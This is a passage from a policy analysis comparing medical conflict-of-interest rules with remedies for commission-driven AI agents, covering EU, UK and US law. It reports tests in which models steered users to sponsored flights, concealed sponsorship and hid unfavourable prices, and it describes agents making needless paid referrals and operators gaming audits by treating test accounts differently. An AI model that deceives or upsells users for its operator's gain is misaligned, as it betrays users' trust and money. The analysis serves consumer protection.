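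Doctors who lose a large part of their income will demand compensation, and its form matters. Taiwan's higher consultation fee was better than a drug margin because doctors earned it whether or not the patient needed medicine. But a fee for each visit still rewards extra visits. A salary avoids this, although it gives doctors less reason to see more patients.

In 2013, the city of Sanming in China's Fujian province changed how its 22 public hospitals were run, how insurance paid them and how they paid their doctors. Of the mark-up reforms that Zhang and colleagues review, the one at 22 hospitals in Fujian stands out because total spending per patient fell along with drug spending. In Hubei province the total rose, and across 1,880 counties it did not clearly change. Because Sanming made its changes together, it is impossible to tell which of them worked. Other researchers found that spending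 later climbed back to its old level or higher.

If doctors continue to sell drugs, a government can make the profit the same for every drug. CSS Institute favours margins that do not depend on price, which would remove the reason to choose an expensive brand. But a fixed fee can encourage doctors to supply smaller packages. English practices that dispense drugs tend to do this, and *Physician Dispensing and Drug Expenditures* attributes it to such a fee. If a practice earns £2 per package, it makes £2 from one box of 60 tablets and £4 from two boxes of 30.

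Governments also have to track more than the product they have separated from the advice. China's reform would have looked like a great success if judged only by drug bills. To detect substitution, an insurer needs to follow each patient's total bill and separate changes in fees from changes in the amount of care. It also needs to count patients, because a doctor can keep every bill the same and treat more people.

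### What patients give up

Separation makes patients spend more time getting medicine. A sick person who used to leave the clinic with medicine now has to find a pharmacy, and in the early days of Korea's reform some had to visit several because no single pharmacy stocked everything they needed. Kim and Ruger report that the inconvenience lessened as people adapted, but that travel and lost time still restricted access.

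If dispensing raises a patient's drug costs by 20 to 30 francs a year, as in the Zurich figures, and saves four trips to a pharmacy, each avoided trip costs roughly 5 to 7.50 francs. Many people would happily pay that, particularly in the countryside, where support for dispensing was strongest in the cantonal vote. The cities of Zurich and Winterthur voted against it. Insurance covers most of the cost, however, so people who never use the service help to pay for it.

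Governments have tried to protect access by limiting where and when separation applies. Taiwan started with regions that had at least one pharmacy for every three clinics. It also let doctors dispense to children under three, people over 65 and patients with certain urgent symptoms. These exemptions were broad, and in the months after the reform, Taipei and Kaohsiung clinics without a pharmacist still dispensed drugs at about half of visits.

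South Korea exempted islands and rural areas with few medical services from its rule separating prescribing from dispensing, so pharmacists there may supply drugs without a doctor's prescription. Yuk and Han compared 309 pharmacies in exempt areas with about 16,000 elsewhere. After adjustment for differences between pharmacies and regions, painkillers and related drugs made up 3.2 percentage points more of the exempt pharmacies' drug purchases, and steroids 0.7 points more. There was no clear difference for antibiotics or psychiatric drugs.

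Some of that gap may reflect need, since people in remote farming and fishing areas may have more aches and pains. But the South Korean government has reported many cases of harm from misused drugs in the exempt areas. Residents there avoid a long journey for medicine, but they may get it without a doctor checking whether they need it.

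## Which medical rules would carry over to AI agents?

Regular outside testing and a ban on referral payments would carry over most easily, because a few companies run most agents and a tester can give the same agent the same task many times. Rules that separate adviser from seller, or change how the adviser earns money, fit less well because an agent can do much of the work it might otherwise refer elsewhere, and doing that work costs its operator money.

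### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

An agent's user, like a patient, relies on a better-informed adviser. But agents differ from doctors in ways that make some medical rules more useful and others less useful.

An AI agent earns nothing itself, and Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents, unlike human ones, get no satisfaction from being paid. But in the standard model of induced demand, doctors also dislike persuading patients to have care they don't need, which limits how much they do it. An AI agent has no such reluctance unless training gives it something similar, and the people who negotiate the commission never meet the user. This strengthens the case for a rule, provided it applies to the operator. Such a rule would have few companies to cover, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Opinion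 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence.

A biased model can affect millions of users, many more people than a doctor who orders too many scans. Its advice may also differ between users. In the flight-booking test by Wu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 recommended the sponsored flight to wealthier customers 62 percentage points more often than to poorer ones. But testers can find such patterns by repeating a task with different customer profiles, and their findings apply to everyone who uses that version of the model. This strengthens the case for audits and slightly weakens the case for outright bans, which are useful in medicine partly because it is hard to prove that a particular scan was unnecessary.

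Users often pay for an agent's purchases themselves. A well-insured patient has little reason to question a $400 scan, but someone paying $4 for a file conversion may ask whether it is worth the money. That weakens the case for a rule. However, much medical enforcement depends on a large payer such as Medicare. Hardly anyone would sue over $4, so a rule for agents would need to be enforced by a regulator or through a group lawsuit.

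No licensing body can strike off an AI agent as a medical board can strike off a doctor. The lack of a profession to police agents strengthens the case for legislation, but it also makes a rule such as "refer only when necessary" harder to apply. A court can ask other doctors whether a scan was reasonable, but there is no accepted standard for when an agent should pay for a tool.

An affiliated tool can be cheaper or safer than an independent one. An agent that has already read a document may be able to pass it to the operator's own converter at little cost, and the user doesn't have to send a confidential contract to another company. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents run by a platform tend to be faster and more reliable on that platform than agents that users bring. These advantages weaken the case for full separation.

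### US law on paid rankings

US law already forbids companies to mislead consumers about paid recommendations. In 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this rule to LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU described its rankings as objective and unaffected by advertisers' payments, but the FTC alleged that the company sold them to the highest bidder.

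LendEDU ranked companies by how much they paid per click, according to Kelley Drye's *New FTC Settlement Targets Fake Ratings and Reviews*. After learning of the FTC's investigation, LendEDU added a notice suggesting that payments might affect its ratings, but the FTC considered this insufficient. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 and to stop making the claims the FTC had challenged.

An AI operator that sold recommendations while describing them as independent would be in much the same position. Wu and colleagues argue that other behaviour in their tests could also be illegal in a real product. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases, and Qwen 3 Next hid prices in about a quarter of comparisons that would have made the sponsored flight look bad. They add that revealing the details after the user had committed to a product would not fix this.

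The law on deception is less useful against unnecessary referrals. An agent can disclose that its operator earns $1 from the conversion service and still lead the user to pay $4 for nothing. If it calls the service without comment, the FTC would have to argue that its silence was misleading. The sums the FTC collects may also be too small to deter a large company. If OpenAI meets its 2026 advertising target of $2.5 billion, it will take in $350,000 about every 75 minutes, though the FTC would presumably seek more from OpenAI than from a loan-comparison site.

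### European and British rules

The EU's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services in rankings. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a 2026 decision on Google's search engine, the European Commission imposed a €460 million fine and issued cease-and-desist orders covering nine services. The fine was 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company. The finding did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results.

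This rule deals with ownership. An agent that preferred an outside converter because the converter paid a $1 commission would not be favouring its operator's own service. The Act also applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, bans manipulative design on online platforms. ChatGPT now counts as a very large search engine under that Act (Wery, 2026, *ChatGPT est désormais un moteur de recherche au sens du règlement européen*). Very large search engines must assess the risks they create and pay for an independent audit every year. But the Act treats search engines and online platforms as different categories, so this status alone does not bring ChatGPT under the ban on manipulative design.

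On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would close this gap. Its Article 10 would ban every business that deals with consumers online from using deceptive or manipulative interfaces, and the Commission could fine businesses up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). But an agent may choose a tool out of the user's sight, and it is unclear whether that choice would count as part of an interface.

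Article 26 of the proposal covers agents that make contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose how much freedom to give the agent. They could confirm every contract, confirm only some (such as those above a certain price), or let the agent act alone. But if the operator is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user had chosen.

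If a user has told an agent to convert documents without asking, the agent could do so when its operator earns nothing from the conversion service, but would have to stop and ask each time when the operator earns $1. Users who dislike interruptions might then prefer agents without commissions, which would give operators a commercial reason to drop them. That incentive could matter more than the disclosure itself, since people who saw sponsorship labels in experiments still mostly followed the advice. But users may also get used to clicking "yes".

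Article 26 would not cover financial services, so it would not apply to the payday lenders that most models suggested in the tests by Wu and colleagues. It also covers only conflicts of interest, so it would not stop an agent from wasting money for no commercial reason.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after coming into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the subjects on which the proposal needs closer study.

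In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which tells businesses that they are responsible if an agent they use breaks the law. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that a business answers for an agent as it would for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A travel website therefore could not blame its AI supplier for misleading advice. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, warns that a dominant company whose agents favour its own services could also face action under UK competition law.

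### Can sellers shut agents out?

Users can escape a biased agent only if other agents can reach the same sellers. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, set aside a preliminary injunction that Amazon had obtained against Comet, Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500 reports that the court, on the evidence before it, treated the user who directs the agent as the person accessing Amazon's systems under a US law against computer misuse. The ruling helps independent agents, but it concerned one law at an early stage of the case and did not address whether an agent must be loyal to its user.

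Sellers can also restrict agents through their terms of sale. *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that United Airlines barred AI agents in November from buying its tickets, even when the passenger approves the purchase. The airline can cancel bookings that break this rule and close the passenger's frequent-flyer account. Agents may still search for flights and display prices if the customer completes the purchase. United cited concerns about privacy and unintended purchases, and its chief executive reportedly wanted to avoid another middleman.

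### Does an agent owe its user loyalty?

A human agent who buys something for you generally may not secretly profit from it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of someone you send to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If they find the widgets for $9,000, they may not bill you for $10,000 and keep the difference. This is the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first.

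The duty does not bind software directly. In law, agency begins when one person agrees to act for another under that person's control, and a program cannot agree to anything, pay damages or go to prison. Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that finds the same item at $425 and $450 and buys the $450 one because its operator has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty. It is unsettled whether the operator has broken it, though Riedl and Desai expect that courts may draw on agency law in deciding who is liable.

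Riedl and Desai want developers to train loyalty into models alongside helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But models generally give the operator's instructions priority over the user's. OpenAI's published rules for its models set out this order in 2025 and gave the example of a seller's assistant that declines to discuss a competitor's product. That is acceptable if the user knows the assistant works for the seller, but a problem if the user thinks it works for them.

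Companies might voluntarily make their agents loyal to users to reduce their own legal risk. Riedl and Desai point to eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year on protecting users and removing counterfeit goods, and then won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. But Tiffany was a powerful opponent with lawyers, whereas a user who has wasted $4 usually doesn't know it.

In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) of the US advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative propose that legislators impose the duty instead, by holding AI agents to the fiduciary standards that apply to human agents. An agent booking a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that met the user's criteria, whatever commission another airline offered.

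They expect companies to object that loyalty is too complex to define and that nobody fully understands how models work. They reply that a company unable to make its agent act in good faith should not release it. This is persuasive for agents that spend money without supervision, but as a general argument it would also rule out doctors, whose motives nobody can see. Medical law deals with that problem by restricting payments to doctors. A legislator could likewise forbid operators to take commissions, even if nobody fully understands how their models work.

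Loyalty is also harder to define for a file conversion than for a flight. "Cheapest flight that meets the criteria" is a clear test, but if an agent must use a paid tool only when necessary, someone has to decide how many misread words justify spending $4. Regulators could publish standards for common tasks, but they would struggle to cover everything an agent might do.

Consent may be the larger problem, because agency law lets a principal accept an agent's conflict of interest after learning the relevant facts. Operators could ask users to accept commissions when they sign up, and most would probably agree without much thought. A fiduciary law could prevent this only by making some conflicts impossible to waive, which would turn it into a ban on commissions.

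Owens and Law also cite Walmart's statement that customers who used its AI assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who did not, and they call this premium "the floor". But people planning a large purchase may be more likely to use Sparky, so the figure doesn't show how much Sparky increased spending.

### A ban on commissions

A rule modeled on medicine's Anti-Kickback Statute would still let the conversion service charge the user $4, but would bar it from passing $1 to the agent's operator. The operator would then no longer earn more by using the service than by having the agent do the work.

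In the earlier invented audit of 1,000 document tasks, the agent made 320 referrals with a commission and 200 without it. A ban on commissions would therefore cut users' spending on conversions from $1,280 to $800, saving them $480. The operator would lose $320 in commissions. If it recovered all of that through higher fees, users would be only $160 better off.

Some users would also get a poor result, because without the commission the agent would refer 20 fewer tasks that needed the tool. But the conversion service would no longer pay commissions, and if it cut its price from $4 to $3, users would save another $200 on the remaining 200 conversions.

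The operator could evade the ban by renaming the payment. The conversion service might buy $50,000 of advertising from the operator, pay it for "technical support", or offer it cheap shares. In the pathology case, the laboratory allegedly used free and discounted services to win doctors' business. A ban would therefore have to cover anything of value that a seller gives an operator, with exceptions for genuine services at a market price. Regulators would have to decide what that price is, which has constantly caused trouble under the US medical laws.

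A large operator could also buy the conversion service. It would then keep the profit on each $4 sale without receiving a commission from anyone.

### Separation of agent and seller

Separation would prevent that purchase by barring an operator from owning a conversion service that its agent recommends or sharing in the service's profits. The closest medical precedent is South Korea's rule that doctors may not dispense drugs to most outpatients.

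It is hard to say what the operator would have to give up. Prescribing pills and selling them are clearly different activities, but an agent's ability to read a PDF is part of the agent. A rule that stopped operators from selling anything their agents recommend would prevent the agent from converting the file itself and force the user to pay someone else. A more sensible rule would let the agent do any work covered by its ordinary price and forbid extra charges for affiliated tools.

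The operator might respond by removing the converter from its $20 plan and including it in a $50 one. The agent could then advise users to upgrade, which would be as profitable as selling them conversions. The operator could also move the converter to a sister company and keep the profit, much as Taiwanese clinics did when they hired their own pharmacists. Two operators might agree to send tasks to each other's tools. The rule would have to cover profit from all these arrangements.

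Separation would require users to spend more money and time and give up some privacy. If the operator's own tool could convert a file for 50 cents and an independent service charges $4, strict separation would cost the user an extra $3.50 and send the file through another company's computers. These losses are easier to justify for expensive or risky purchases, such as loans, than for file conversions.

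### Flat fees paid by the user

HMOs pay many doctors a salary or a fixed sum per patient. An AI agent's operator could similarly rely on a subscription of, say, $20 a month for its income. But a subscription doesn't remove commissions by itself. ChatGPT's Go plan, for example, still carries advertisements, so the rule would also have to forbid income from referrals.

Even then, the operator's incentives depend on who pays for the tools. If the user pays the $4 on top of the subscription, the operator saves money whenever the agent refers the user to the conversion service, because it avoids the computing cost of reading the pages itself, which might be 30 cents for 200 pages. The operator still has a reason to refer, though a weaker one than a $1 commission would give it.

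If the subscription covers the $4, the operator has the opposite incentive. Five conversions would use up the month's $20, so the agent might avoid the service even for crooked scans that it reads badly on its own. Fixed payments in medicine create the same incentive to withhold care. An operator could evade the purpose of the rule without breaking it, by having the agent skim long documents or by switching to a cheaper model.

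Users may notice this failure more easily than an unnecessary purchase. They would complain about a summary full of garbled words, but they might not notice that a fluent summary had ignored the last 160 pages, so a flat-fee rule would still need some testing.

Its main drawback is that many people would lose free access. Operators could offer a limited free version to attract subscribers, as Shahidi and colleagues suggest, but people who could not afford the full version would get less help.

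### A referral flag with outside audits

The nearest medical precedents are the self-referral flag that GAO proposed and Medicare never adopted, and audits with scripted patients.

In the document example, the operator's log would mark the conversion as a paid referral, and an outside auditor would repeat a sample of tasks with and without the tool. Flagging alone would not reduce overuse, so too many unnecessary paid referrals would have to lead to a consequence, such as a fine or compulsory changes to the agent.

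Such audits could be cheap. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tasks five times without paid tools, once with paid tools that earn a commission, and once with paid tools that don't. At 50 cents a run, the 7,000 runs would cost $3,500. The 520 paid conversions would add $2,080, for a total of $5,580, or about half a cent per user for an operator with a million users. Graders, secure storage and tests of many kinds of task would add to the total, but the cost per user would still be small for a large operator. For a start-up with 2,000 users, the same test would cost $2.79 per user, so a regulator might exempt small companies or pay for their tests.

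An operator could mislabel its income, treat test accounts better than real ones, or choose and pay a friendly auditor. A regulator could reduce the last risk by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a fee on all operators. Users would end up paying that fee, and they would lose some privacy if auditors need real documents.

The EU already requires yearly audits of very large search engines, so it could ask ChatGPT's auditors to measure paid referrals without creating a new audit system. The auditors currently check compliance with the Digital Services Act, which does not limit unnecessary paid referrals.

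### A duty to offer an unaffiliated option

US doctors must list other suppliers of a scan, and an AI agent could face a similar duty. It would have to show the user an independent conversion service before using the affiliated one.

A list of suppliers does not prevent an unnecessary referral. A better version of the rule would include the agent's own work among the options, with an honest estimate of its quality. For example, the agent could say that it can convert the file itself at no extra charge, with about two errors per page, or use a paid service that makes fewer errors.

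The operator could satisfy the rule with a poor alternative. It might pick a $9 independent converter, place it at the bottom of the screen and describe it without enthusiasm. It could also exaggerate the errors in the agent's own work. A regulator could require the cheapest suitable option, but someone would still have to judge which options are suitable.

More options don't always help buyers, even when the operator is honest. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that sells two products while a third is available elsewhere. The products differ in quality, and shoppers give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out. An AI assistant picks the best two of the three for each shopper to compare.

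If the platform sells the high- and middle-quality products, adding the outside option can raise the prices of both. The middle-quality seller would have to cut its price for everyone to win shoppers who are unwilling to pay much, so it may give up on those shoppers and charge its other customers more. Some shoppers can also end up worse off even though their best option is on the list and has become cheaper. A low price catches their attention, and they switch to a lower-quality product when the quality they lose is worth more to them than the money they save.

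Guo and colleagues' result is theoretical, and the assistant in their model earns no commission. The result is still a reason to test a duty of this kind before imposing it widely. In the same model, shoppers avoid the distorted comparison if the agent selects the best product and asks them only to approve it, but this works only if they can trust the agent.

The duty would also take up users' time. Someone who delegates 50 small tasks a day does not want 50 lists of alternatives. Applying the duty only above a spending threshold would help, but operators could then avoid it by splitting a $20 purchase into five $4 purchases. Independent sellers would also have to accept the agent, and United's ban shows that some will not.

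### The five remedies compared

| Remedy | Medical precedent | In the document example | Likely evasion | Main cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on commissions | Anti-Kickback Statute | The service can't pay the operator $1 | Rename the payment, or buy the service | Higher fees |
| Separation of agent and seller | South Korea's ban on doctors dispensing drugs | The operator can't profit from the converter | Sister companies, or a dearer plan that includes the tool | Lost savings, convenience and privacy |
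| Flat fees paid by the user | Salaries and fixed payments per patient | The operator earns $20 a month however the agent works | Cheaper models and skimmed documents | Less free access, risk of too little work |
| Referral flag and outside audits | GAO's proposed flag, tests with scripted patients | An auditor reruns the task without the converter | Detect test accounts, mislabel income | Small audit fee, some loss of privacy |
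| Duty to offer an unaffiliated option | Written list of other scan suppliers | The user also sees an independent converter and the agent's own offer | Show a poor alternative | Interruptions, possibly higher prices |
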